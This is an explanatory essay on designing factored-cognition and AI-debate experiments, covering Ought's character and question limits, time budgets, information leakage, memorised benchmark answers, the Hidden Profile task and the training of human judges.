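In Ought's 2019 game with Pitchfork reviews, each judge could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions of two experts, one honest and one malicious, who had both read the whole review. Each question went to a new judge with the same limits, so the process ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking any questions.

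Neither expert could fake a quote. This rule lets the judges at the bottom of the tree settle a small enough dispute by reading the quoted text, instead of having to choose which expert to believe. An expert can still choose misleading quotes, and the honest expert then has to find other quotes that correct the impression.

Ought's 2019 talk shows how a question moves down such a tree. The experts have read an article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice, and the judge must decide whether the plan could have worked. The judge asks for the best argument that the first answer is better than the second, and then asks how strong that argument is. A second judge sees only that last question and the experts' two replies, and can ask further questions. Eventually a judge faces a choice they can make using only what is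 on the screen.

The two limits interact, so a judge who wants longer replies has to ask fewer questions. The Pitchfork question, for example, takes 91 characters. If the 650 characters have to cover that question, two candidate answers of 100 characters each and the replies to six questions, each reply can be only about 60 characters, or ten words.

A cap on questions also leaves the total amount of work almost unrestricted, because it limits how widely each judge can branch but not how deep the tree can grow. If every judge asked all six questions, two layers below the root would need 42 further judges, and a third layer would add 216. Ought reports one extreme tree under such a cap that ran for over two months without a decision at the root. It had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, worked on by 22 people.

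Players can get around the cap on questions by asking questions that contain many others. In 2019, players tried always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide between the answers, then following it. They also tried asking each expert for a complete, layered argument at the start. Ought's 2020 experiment works much like the second strategy, because the experts wrote the whole tree of claims in advance and the judges asked nothing. It therefore needed no limit on questions and relied on the limit on the length of quotes instead.

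### Budgets passed down the tree

A time budget attached to the root caps the total time spent on the whole tree. In Mosaic, Ought gave each workspace an amount of time that its worker could spend there or pass on to subquestions. Suppose the root has 40 minutes, and its worker uses four and gives nine to each of four subquestions. Each of those four workers uses one minute and gives two minutes to each of four further subquestions. The resulting 21 workspaces use 4 + 4 + 32 = 40 minutes in total. The workers at the bottom can hardly subdivide their questions again with only two minutes each, so the tree stops growing without a depth limit.

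The same arithmetic works for budgets measured in characters, tokens or questions. Each budget makes workers decide which subquestions deserve the most effort, a skill that fixed limits don't test.

Budgets also introduce a new source of failure. A worker has to guess how hard a subquestion is before anyone has tried it, and one bad guess near the top can leave a whole branch with too little budget. The result looks like a failure of decomposition, although a better allocation might have produced the right answer. Workers may also hoard time or waste it. Participants in the Mosaic sessions were unsure whether to use all the time their part of the tree had or return what they could not use well, and by the end of 2018 they had not settled on norms that everyone followed. An experimenter should write down a rule for this before the experiment starts and record how much budget each branch received,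 so that the analysis can identify branches that received too little.

Ought thought the question-answering system itself should eventually decide how to allocate the work, by answering questions such as which workspace to show a particular participant next. A fixed split is a safer starting point for an experiment, because it keeps the quality of the allocation from varying between trees.

### When the limits differ between conditions

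In Ought's 2020 experiment, a judge at depth 1 saw up to 400 characters, while a judge of the top step at depth 2 saw up to 600 (400 of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal).

If depth 2 had clearly won, it would have been unclear whether the second layer or the 200 extra characters caused the improvement. One bounded worker with 600 characters might have done just as well. Ought thought the real difference in characters was smaller, because some of the extra ones came from a fixed template and gave the judge no new information, but it did not measure how much smaller.

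Ought saw little difference between the depths, which makes the flaw less damaging, since the extra text should have helped depth 2 if it mattered at all. The flaw would be serious if the gap were larger. Experimenters can avoid it by giving depth-1 judges 600 characters as well. Cutting the top step at depth 2 to 400 instead would leave only 200 characters for all the subclaims, or 50 each if there are four, which is too short for most claims. Deciding in advance what counts towards the limit also helps. Template text that is identical in every trial could be left out, but everything that varies should count.

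The amount of text each worker sees has to stay the same as the tree gets deeper. The total across the tree will still grow, and it should, because the point of decomposition is to read more text with more workers.

### Limits for language models

Experimenters can control what a language model reads more exactly than what a person reads, because the model has only the text they put into the call and what it learned in training.

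The setup most similar to Ought's game is AI debate with a document hidden from the judge. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two models read a text from QuALITY and argue for opposing answers, while the judge, also a model, sees only the transcript. Each debater argues both sides of every question, in case one answer is easier to defend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes earlier experiments in which the judge saw only short verified quotes, a rule like Ought's. It also reports that when no text was hidden, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly.

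A drawback of hiding a document, as the DeepMind paper also points out, is that it takes away information but leaves the judge's reasoning intact. Unlike a judge who merely has not read a film review, someone overseeing a far more capable AI system may have trouble following an argument even with all the facts.

The alternative is to choose a weaker judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and less capable models or people without expertise in the subject as judges. The debaters discussed scientific and technological developments in three turns each, with a limit of 100 words per turn, so a judge would read about 600 words. The limit was only an instruction to the debaters, much like the requests that Ought dropped. Human judges improved from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6%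 after it.

Using weaker models as judges gave a much less useful floor than withholding texts. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 84.9% of the time before reading a debate and 90.4% after. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance. An experimenter who withholds texts can lower the floor by hiding more, but a weaker judge's floor depends on what the model already knows and has to be measured again for every topic and model.

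#### Fresh contexts

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which a model can hand a subtask to a new call, which starts with a fresh context (the text a model can see while it writes) and returns only its result. This is almost the same as Ought's isolated workspace. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the complete record includes the lower call's working even though the call above never sees it. Experimenters want both the isolation and the complete record, because they need to keep reasoning from spreading during the experiment and to inspect all of it afterwards.

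*Recursive Language Models* (2025) deals with texts too long for the model to read at once. The text stays outside the model's context, in a programming environment, and the model writes code to look up pieces of it or pass them to further calls. This is the software version of Ought's pointers, and it has the same loophole. A fresh context limits what passes between workers but not how much each one reads. The top-level model can open any amount of the text, and can send a helper the whole question and half the document. A test of factored cognition would also need to cap the length of each call.

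Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether such a setup works on longer material than it was trained on. They trained Qwen3-30B on short versions of several tasks, both on its own and with different kinds of harness (the software surrounding the model). One task, OOLONG, involves sorting through many short entries. The models were trained on 32,000-token versions and tested on 256,000-token versions.

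The recursive harness lets the model send pieces of the text to helper calls. With it, the model performed nearly as well on long versions of the tasks as on short ones. The model alone learned the short tasks at least as well but kept much less of that performance on the long ones. A harness that let the model write code but not call helpers also did well on tasks that a short program can do, such as tracing paths through a graph. On OOLONG, which requires understanding each entry, the model did better with helpers.

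This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting up the reading, because in the harness without helpers, Zhang and colleagues also removed the limit on how much program output the model sees. The 600 and 400 characters in the film-review experiment are the same kind of flaw. A version with the output limit and no helpers would separate the two effects.

Fresh contexts can also help a worker, which complicates their use as a limit. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tests models on the same problem by itself, alongside a second problem, after a long passage of Shakespeare, and late in a chat about other problems. According to its subtitle, the added context "silently shortens" the model's reasoning. A model that reads a whole document may therefore do worse than a tree of isolated workers partly because most of the document is irrelevant. To measure how much of the tree's advantage comes from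 this, an experimenter could pad each worker's context with irrelevant text until it is as long as the full document. If the advantage disappears, the tree helped mainly by keeping irrelevant text out of each worker's context.

#### Caps on tokens, input and verdicts

A cap on thinking tokens is the nearest thing to a time limit for a model. In the comparison by Tran and Kiela, the single model gets a whole budget B, and a sequence of k workers gets B/k each. With 1,000 tokens and five steps, every worker has 200. This can leave too little to work with, since a total of 100 tokens produced essentially no useful reasoning in either arrangement. It also assumes that all steps are equally hard, unlike a budget that a worker can distribute. And the cap covers only the reasoning, so it does nothing to limit what the workers read. (Some models also use far fewer thinking tokens than the cap allows,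 so the cap doesn't always measure what they spent.)

Researchers sometimes limit a model's input for practical reasons and unintentionally create a bounded worker. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a model that judges whether an AI agent handled a simulated customer's request properly. The judge sees only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and if the whole transcript is longer than 12,000 characters, the software replaces the middle with a marker. Ought's experts chose the 200 characters they thought were relevant, but these rules select text by position, so the judge cannot see a decisive error that appears after character 600 of a result. The paper lists these rules among the limits of its procedure. An experimenter who uses a model as a judge should check for such cuts, because they can make both the floor and the ceiling come out too low.

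An experiment can also limit how many verdicts each worker gives. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had models use long lists of criteria to grade attempts to replicate research papers. They compared a single call that gave all the verdicts with sharding, in which several calls each gave a few. To make the comparison fair, they also tested a single call with the same total budget as the separate calls combined.

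Claude Opus 4.8 graded one submission on 116 criteria. Its agreement with expert graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.79 when the criteria were split across calls and 0.60 when one call handled them all. The single call still scored 0.60 with the larger token budget. The models were apparently limited by attention per criterion before they were limited by tokens.

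The limit helps only if the load is too heavy for the worker. On assessments of clinical trials with 22 questions each, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 0.34 to 0.42 when it answered one question per call, while stronger models did not improve. The tightest limit is not always best. In one comparison, groups of 32 criteria reached 0.86, while single criteria reached only 0.73 and used about 23 times as many input tokens.

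Akinwande and colleagues gave every call in this experiment the full submission, limiting how much each worker decides but not how much it reads. The withheld-text experiments do the reverse, so the two are useful to compare. An experiment that imposed each limit separately and then both together could show how much accuracy a tree loses because its workers see too little and how much it gains because each has less to decide.

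## Keeping outside information away from the workers

Leakage is any route by which a worker gets the answer, or information about the whole task that their piece should have left out. For example, limiting a worker to 400 characters of a review does not help if the worker remembers the other 4,600. If a worker already knows the answer, a correct result is not evidence that decomposition worked, because the worker would have given the same answer without a tree.

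Leaks also tend to help the tree more than the floor. Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of having already read the review. A lone bounded worker will have read it in 5% of trials. In a tree of 18 workers, at least one will have read it in about 60% of trials, and that person can put what they remember into their report. The tree would then beat the floor partly because it contains more people who might have read the review.

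### Workers who see several parts of a tree

In Ought's film-review experiment, many participants judged more than one step of the same tree. Ought called the worst outcome "information contamination", meaning that a judge rates a step differently because of what they saw elsewhere.

In the example about the film that China had banned, the judge of the top step has to spot the jump from the fourth subclaim to the root claim. If the same person had earlier rated that subclaim and seen a quote praising the film's artistry, they might reject the root claim because of that quote. The experimenters would then wrongly credit the judge with spotting the gap without outside information.

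When possible, Ought avoided assigning people to trees they had already worked on. It showed each participant either the depth-1 or the depth-2 version of a tree, never both. It also asked participants whether they were contaminated and excluded the judgments of those who said yes.

The last safeguard depends on participants noticing what influenced them and admitting it. Someone who has read dozens of similar claims may not realise that a quote from last week is affecting their rating, and if admitting contamination means losing paid work, participants have a reason not to report it. Ought also made its instructions for dealing with contamination more specific during data collection, so early and late participants followed slightly different rules.

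Ought's remedy was a larger pool of participants, and the number needed is modest. At depths 1 and 2, Ought collected 1,896 judgments on 49 trees, or about 39 per review. If nobody judged the same review twice, that would take about 39 people, who could all then move on to the next review. With only four judgments per step, about 21 people would be enough for an average tree. Keeping them all available is harder, because Ought also had to give its participants a steady supply of work. An experimenter who can't avoid repeat judges can at least log what each one saw and compare their ratings with ratings of the same step by people new to the review.

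Language models don't have this problem if each step goes to a new call.

### What people know before they start

Ought used its depth-0 results to check for outside knowledge. The median rating was 50%, and 20 of 51 guesses were correct. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 27% to 53%. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, even 53% accuracy would mean they knew only about 6% of the answers, so widespread knowledge of the reviews is unlikely.

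The check is much weaker for individuals. Ought collected about 17 ratings per claim at depth 0, so one or two people who had read the review would hardly move the median. At depth 2, where as few as four people rated a step, one such person could move it a lot. It would help to ask every participant whether they have read the review or seen the film, and to look for people who are confident and correct without evidence.

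Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the same kind of check on AI debates about science-fiction stories from QuALITY. Judges who saw a question and two possible answers, but neither the story nor a debate, chose correctly 48% of the time if they were models and 60% if they were people. *CLADE* (2026), a paper on language models that answer from incomplete documents, corrects such scores for lucky guesses. The usual correction is

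share known = (accuracy - chance) / (1 - chance)

In *CLADE*, a small model picked the right disease for a drug from five options 25.1% of the time. If it chose evenly among the options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only about 6% of the answers. By the same calculation, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study knew, or could work out from the wording, about 20%. However, people who don't know the answer rarely choose evenly when some options are implausible. The human judges saw each story only once, so they couldn't learn the plot in one debate and use it in the next.

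People can also bring opinions to a task, not just knowledge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports good results with judges who had no strong opinion at the start, but it did not test judges with strong prior views. Experiments that use claims about obscure films also leave this untested, and real overseers will often have opinions. Carro and colleagues asked judges for their beliefs before each debate so they could measure how much those beliefs changed.

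### Subquestions that say too much

Subquestions can give workers outside information even if the workers have no prior knowledge. *Text Modular Networks* (2020), which describes a system that learns to split questions, gives the example "When was the 44th US President born?" A natural subquestion asks who the 44th president was, but the system might ask "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" Hawaii comes from the source paragraph, so the worker receives a fact that the original question did not contain. The system therefore measures the proportion of words in a decomposition that appear in neither the original question nor an earlier answer. In a film-review experiment, the same measure would flag a subquestion that names a character only a reader of the review could know about.

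Some systems give each worker the original question. In *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (2025), a study of multi-step questions about personal information, the prompt for each subquestion contains the original question, the list of subquestions and some retrieved information. Tran and Kiela's sequence of workers was set up similarly. A worker who knows what an answer is for can give a more useful one, but seeing the original question also lets it skip the subquestion and answer the original directly.

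Researchers can search the messages for the answer. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no keywords related to the final answer in its planner's subquestions, which averaged two per problem and about 60 tokens in total. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) passes reasoning from one model to another and looks for the earliest point where that reasoning states the answer. For a mathematics benchmark whose answers are whole numbers, a program searches for the number. For other tasks, a separate model searches, with instructions not to solve the problem or combine hints from different places.

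Both methods make mistakes. A number can turn up by coincidence as an intermediate result, and a subquestion such as "Is the reviewer being sarcastic when he praises the ending?" reveals a lot about the answer without containing any of its words. A more direct test is to show a fresh worker the list of subquestions, without any replies, and ask the root question. If that worker does better than one who sees only the root question, the subquestions are leaking information.

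Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) isolated their workers more strictly in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. A model received a multiple-choice question and listed subquestions. It answered each subquestion that did not depend on another in a new context, which contained that subquestion and a fixed set of instructions and examples. The answers returned to the planning step, which revised the list until it had enough information to answer the original question. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asked in separate contexts when each band had formed. A final step received the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chose an option.

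Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this isolation by adding to each question a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points when the model reasoned step by step in one context, by 29.1 points when it wrote and answered subquestions in one context, and by 9.2 points when it answered each subquestion in a separate context. The isolated workers received the remark only if a subquestion repeated it, so much of the remaining drop probably came from the planning and final steps, which used the original question.

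Without the planted remark, accuracy averaged 81.8% over four sets of questions when the model used separate contexts, compared with 86.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that couldn't be answered without more context, then asked them again without fixing them. An experimenter who adds context to repair such subquestions has to make sure the addition doesn't reveal the rest of the task.

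### Planners and aggregators that see everything

The worker who combines the replies usually needs the root question. If that worker can answer it alone, the other workers may have contributed nothing to a correct result. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, measured this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model received a mathematics problem with four candidate solutions and had to give its own answer. In a control condition, it received only the problem.

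| Correct candidates among the four | Model sees the candidates | Model solves afresh | Majority vote of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four candidates were wrong, the model still found the right answer 15.5% of the time. It may have solved some of these problems from scratch rather than combining correct pieces of flawed solutions, because it did better in the control, which had no candidates. The candidates clearly helped when at least two were correct. With exactly one correct candidate, the average gain was large but the statistical test was inconclusive. The results cover one model and 60 problems.

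Farmanfarmaian also built a task in which the answer is the sum of two numbers, each given in a different wrong candidate. The model scored 76.7% with the candidates and 0% without them, so the comparison can detect when the candidates contribute to the answer.

The equivalent control for a tree is to run the final worker with everything it normally sees except the replies from the workers below it. If its accuracy is close to that of the whole tree, the other workers contributed little. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a related test in which they planted a mistake in one step of the reasoning and let the model continue. The final answer changed for 33.6% of questions with separate contexts, compared with 9.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some mistakes are harmless, so the figure should not be 100%, but a final worker that never changes its answer is not using the other workers'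 replies.

Planners need the root question too, but they don't necessarily need the text. A planner who has read the review can put its content into the subquestions. Ought's experts had read the review, but the judges' task was to check their arguments. An expert's knowledge is a leak only if the experimenters claim that the tree produced the answer by itself.

### Texts that a model has already read

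Language models bring a lot of outside knowledge to a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that leakage of test questions into models has worsened sharply, including in base models, which have had no fine-tuning. It counts a test item as leaked at three levels, depending on whether the model reproduces only the question, the accompanying passage or options as well, or the answer too. In a withheld-text experiment, a model that can reproduce the passage already has the material the experimenters are trying to hide, even if it can't reproduce the answer. The paper makes an exception for WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word, because a model that has seen one sentence can write the other.

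The easiest check is to ask the questions without providing the text, as *LastingBench* (2025) does to find memorised answers in long-document benchmarks. Scores can be high even without it.

- *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) found that three models answered 31% to 78% of the questions in existing benchmarks with no documents. After a method called SeedRG regenerated the questions, GPT-5's score without documents fell to 1.4% on HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions. New questions from a simpler method still left scores of 18% to 53%.
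- *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents on four benchmarks with their search tools switched off. On average, they got 38.9% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts.

Workers that already know the answers start with higher accuracy, which leaves less room for improvement. In the original benchmarks, the right documents raised accuracy by 18 to 54 points, compared with 42 to 76 in the regenerated ones.

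In 2020 Ought published the complete data from its film review experiment, including the claims, the arguments, and the judges' ratings and explanations. A current language model used to repeat the experiment may therefore have trained on the results.

### Why one wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance

Asking each question once without the text and removing those the model answers correctly will miss some questions it can answer from memory, because models don't recall a fact every time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) calls a single response a noisy estimate of whether a model knows something, and uses eight responses.

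Suppose a model recalls some fact in 40% of attempts. A filter that asks the model about the fact once, and removes the question if the answer is right, will keep the question 60% of the time. If five workers in a tree then each try to recall the fact, at least one will succeed 92% of the time. Asking eight times and removing questions that the model gets right more than half the time would be even worse, since this question would be kept 83% of the time. Removing every question that the model gets right at least once in eight attempts would remove this one 98% of the time.

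That stricter rule works only for open-ended questions. On a true-or-false claim, random guessing would be right at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time, so the filter would remove nearly every claim. Repeating the question doesn't help much, because a model that knows nothing may still say "true" every time and be right about half the claims. Experimenters can estimate how much a model knows across a whole set of true-or-false claims, but they can't reliably tell which ones it knows.

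Asking an open-ended version of the question doesn't fully solve this, because a model may recognise an answer it can't produce. *Inside-Out* (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from models without any documents. For some questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right, although a method that scores answers from the model's internal state would have ranked the right answer first. A judge in a tree only has to recognise the right answer, so it might use knowledge that an open-ended check misses.

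A filter also has to test the model that will be used as the worker. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long case files, asked three models to answer without the files and to abstain if unsure. It removed the 190 of 1,604 questions that at least two of them got right. This rule is reasonable for a public benchmark, but it can keep questions that one of the three can answer without the files, which is a problem for anyone who uses that model as a worker.

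*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows that a filter built with one model can fail badly on another. It took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a state examination for judges and dropped those that one model could answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, that model scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. A low score for the model that did the filtering proves very little, because the filter selected the questions that model gets wrong.

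### Changing the text

Experimenters don't have to guess which answers a model already knows if they change the text so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses four altered versions of each document. The same kinds of alteration can be adapted to the review of the film about activists, which mentions that one activist has finished college.

| Version | Change to the review | Correct verdict on "the film features high-school activists" |
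|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The remark about college appears in different words | Still false |
| Irrelevant material | The review gains paragraphs of similar length from another review | Still false |
| Evidence removed | Every clue to the activists' ages disappears | The review doesn't say |
| Fact changed | Every clue now points to high school | True |

The last version is the most useful for detecting leaks. If the tree's answer is still "false", its workers probably relied on memory or on general expectations about such films. The editor has to change every clue, because a leftover mention of college would make the altered review contradict itself. Changing the characters' names is a weaker precaution because a model may still recognise a well-known plot.

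Using texts newer than the model's training data is simpler, but researchers need fresh ones for every new model. A new review may also discuss an old film, and a worker with a search tool can look it up. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead trains the model on text with the names removed. Without any context, an ordinary model of three billion parameters answered about 40% of the questions in two sets of facts, while the version trained on anonymised text answered at most 4%. The models tested had 135 million to three billion parameters, which may be too small for difficult reading.

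A placebo test gives workers realistic evidence that is unrelated to the question, such as quotes from a different review. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the wording, the format or the workers' own knowledge. But a placebo can also lower accuracy. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the candidate solutions with solutions to other problems, accuracy fell to 16.4 points below that of a model that saw no candidates. A tree that beats its placebo may therefore still do worse than a worker who sees no evidence, so it is worth running a no-evidence condition as well.

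### Whether the evidence is really divided

Even without a leak, one worker may hold all the evidence it needs to answer the question. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that HotpotQA questions often share words with a sentence that contains the answer, so a model can match the words and ignore the other steps. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) describes a related shortcut called disconnected reasoning, in which a model looks separately at two parts of the material, neither of which holds all the necessary facts, and combines its two outputs. This shortcut accounted for a substantial amount of models' progress on HotpotQA.

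A tree may succeed on such questions because one worker got lucky or because the merge was trivial. To find out, experimenters can give each worker's piece of text and the root question to a fresh worker, then measure how often these workers get the answer from one piece alone.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing groups of models with single models at equal cost, gives a formal condition for when communication can add information:

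I(Y; X1, ..., XK | Xshared) > 0

Y is the correct answer, Xshared is the material every worker sees, and X1 to XK are the pieces that each go to only one worker. The condition requires that the pieces together add information about the answer beyond what the shared material provides. If they don't, the workers' messages can't either, because of the data processing inequality.

In a withheld-text experiment, the shared material should be little more than the question. If the workers are copies of a model that has memorised the review, the whole review is effectively shared, and the left side of the condition is zero no matter how carefully the experimenters split the text.

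The condition concerns all the pieces together because each may be worthless alone. Suppose three independent fair coin flips are recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two flips give a worker no information about Y, because the third is still equally likely to make it 0 or 1, but all three determine it. Testing one piece at a time can therefore show that a question is too easy to need a tree, but failure on every piece doesn't show that the pieces are useless together.

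#### The Hidden Profile experiment

Dividing the evidence lets workers gain from communicating, but only if they share what they have and use what they receive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this in late 2026 with a task called Hidden Profile, based on a 1985 design by the psychologists Stasser and Titus. Five copies of a model have to choose the best of four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. Every copy sees the same four criteria, on which a decoy looks best. The other six favour the right candidate, but each copy sees only two of them.

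With all ten criteria, the right candidate wins 38 points to 32, but in each copy's partial view, the decoy leads by 6 points. These totals are consistent with the decoy scoring 5 on each shared criterion and 2 on each of the others, and the right candidate scoring the reverse. A copy that sees six criteria would then give the decoy 24 points and the right candidate 18.

Copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, worked on 200 such problems. In the placebo condition, the software replaced each message in the debate with one of similar length from a different problem.

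| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Five copies with partial views, voting | 7.7% |
| Five copies with partial views, debating for three rounds | 18.2% |
| The same debate with placebo messages | 24.8% |
| Random choice among four candidates | 25.0% |

Debate beat voting but did worse than the placebo and worse than chance. Every copy mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of problems. Most copies started with the decoy, and when the four others also named it, a copy gave it up only 4.4% of the time. With placebo messages, copies gave it up 63% of the time. The placebo probably did better because unrelated messages pushed the copies off the decoy and towards random choices, which would explain why its score was so close to 25%.

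Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the comparison with the placebo is imperfect. The placebo debates used 48% more tokens, and the same four candidate names appeared in every problem, so even an unrelated message could point to one of them. In a smaller run, DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons at length before answering, solved all 50 problems with the full evidence and none from partial views. About 94% of its text was private reasoning that the other copies never saw.

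Each copy in this experiment tried to answer the whole question, and then the copies argued about it. A factored-cognition tree would more likely ask each worker for the scores in its view and have another worker add them up. This keeps the decoy from misleading workers, because none of them picks a candidate until all the scores are in. The experiment did not test this arrangement, but one model with all the scores was right 92.5% of the time, which suggests that collecting them would have solved most of the problem.

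## Recruiting and training human workers

Participants in a decomposition experiment differ in skill and improve with practice, and both can distort the comparison between a tree and a lone worker. A tree may do better because stronger readers happened to work on it. A group that judges shallow trees in the first weeks and deep ones later may do better on the deep ones only because it has had more practice.

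### Strangers taking ten-minute turns

Relay, an experiment Ben Goldhaber ran for Ought in autumn 2018, shows that failures are hard to interpret when nobody knows what the participants could have done alone. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical idea and a working program. One simple problem is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in an editor. The next player then took over the notes and code. A relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website checks automatically.

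Ought reports 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in all. Players solved four problems. The average problem got seven attempts, or 70 minutes, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. One relay ran to 41 turns, so the others got about an hour each, and part of every turn went on reading what earlier players had left. Many of the 36 unsolved problems may simply have needed more time. (On one, 13 attempts led to an answer that was wrong by only a hundred-millionth, which still counted as unsolved.)

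Some players would have failed even alone because they lacked programming skill, but Ought saw other reasons not to blame decomposition. Strangers introduced bugs into the shared code, and nobody could be confident that earlier work was sound. The players in the 41-turn relay made substantial progress, but a one-line bug was still there at the last turn. A player with ten minutes has little chance of finding one wrong line in a long program written by strangers.

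Players also had to learn to leave the problem in a better state for the next person, instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. According to Ought, this tended to take several attempts. The 98 players averaged fewer than three attempts, and a small number of them did much of the work, so most were probably still learning when they stopped.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a task that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber later thought that Relay supported few conclusions about factored cognition, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures. He did learn a rule of thumb for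 designing strategies, which was to decide first what each piece of work should produce.

Relay would have been much more informative if every player had first spent 70 minutes alone on a similar puzzle. If half of them had solved it, the relays' four successes out of 40 would point to a large loss from dividing the work, but if only a tenth had, the relays would have matched solo performance.

### From volunteers to paid contractors

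After these problems, Ought moved Relay to fixed teams. In its early Mosaic sessions, it had also wanted the same people to come back and improve their strategies together. It kept the groups small and recruited people who knew the research, because the design was still changing week to week and a larger study would have been out of date before it finished.

In 2019 Ought started hiring contractors at $25 an hour to act as judges, honest experts and malicious experts. It wanted people who could commit five to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because the roles take time to learn, and it expected language skills to matter more than mathematics or engineering. By October, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week. The average was about two and a half hours each, half the minimum Ought had asked for, so either most people worked very little or a small group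 did most of the work.

Ought had hoped that the participants would also discover how to decompose questions. It expected good strategies to emerge if it set the rules of a game, gave players feedback and let many people try to win. Players did invent some strategies. In one, the judge asks the experts to split each answer into separate claims and give evidence for each. In another, the judge asks them how likely each answer is to be better and which parts are likely to mislead. But many strategies were too specific to the game, and Ought thought none was sufficient by itself. It concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, would have to work on strategies intensively rather than occasionally. From then on, employees would devise the strategies and participants would carry them out, starting with single-layer trees.

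An experiment is easier to interpret when different people write the strategy and follow it. When players do both, a wrong verdict can come from a bad plan or from bad execution. When employees write the plan, the experimenters can check whether each judge followed it. The result then applies only to people who have learned that plan, so the experimenters should publish the training materials with the data. Training can also coach judges towards the result the researchers expect, so it should use texts that are not in the experiment and should not mention that result.

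### How practice can look like a gain from depth

Suppose that tree depth makes no difference and a group's accuracy depends only on how many weeks it has practised. The group is right 60% of the time in its first week, then 66%, 70% and 72% in the next three. One experimenter gives everybody depth-1 trees for two weeks and then depth-2 trees. Another splits the group at random and gives the two halves these depths in opposite orders.

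| Week | Accuracy | Single order | Split group, first half | Split group, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Depth 1 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| 2 | 66% | Depth 1 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| 3 | 70% | Depth 2 | Depth 2 | Depth 1 |
| 4 | 72% | Depth 2 | Depth 2 | Depth 1 |

With the single order, the group scores 63% at depth 1 and 71% at depth 2, so the second layer seems to add eight points. With the split group, both depths average 67%, which correctly shows that the second layer has no effect. Practice can also hide a loss in accuracy, since if depth 2 lowered accuracy by five points, the single order would still show a gain of three.

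Deeper trees also give people more practice, because they contain more steps to judge. In the film-review experiment, Ought (2020) collected 344 judgments at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, so participants had far more chance to get used to the depth-2 format, even if both kinds of tree were available throughout. Experimenters can reduce this effect by giving everyone the same number of practice steps in each format before the real trials.

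Splitting the group works less well if people carry a skill from one condition to the other. A judge who has learned at depth 2 to look for missing steps may keep doing so at depth 1, making the depth-1 trees look better than they would with new judges. A simple check is to compare the halves using only the first two weeks, before anyone has switched. In their study of AI debate, Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate. This rules out carry-over between debates, but every verdict comes from a beginner, and researchers cannot separate a judge's skill from the debate's difficulty.

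### Training before the experiment

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 workers through a platform called Pareto for their debates about stories and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the workers answered 24 practice questions, six in each of the four formats the study compared, and learned the correct answers afterwards. These questions were easy and came from a different source than the hard questions in the main experiment, so no one saw the answer to a hard question in advance. The researchers used a second week to filter the workers.

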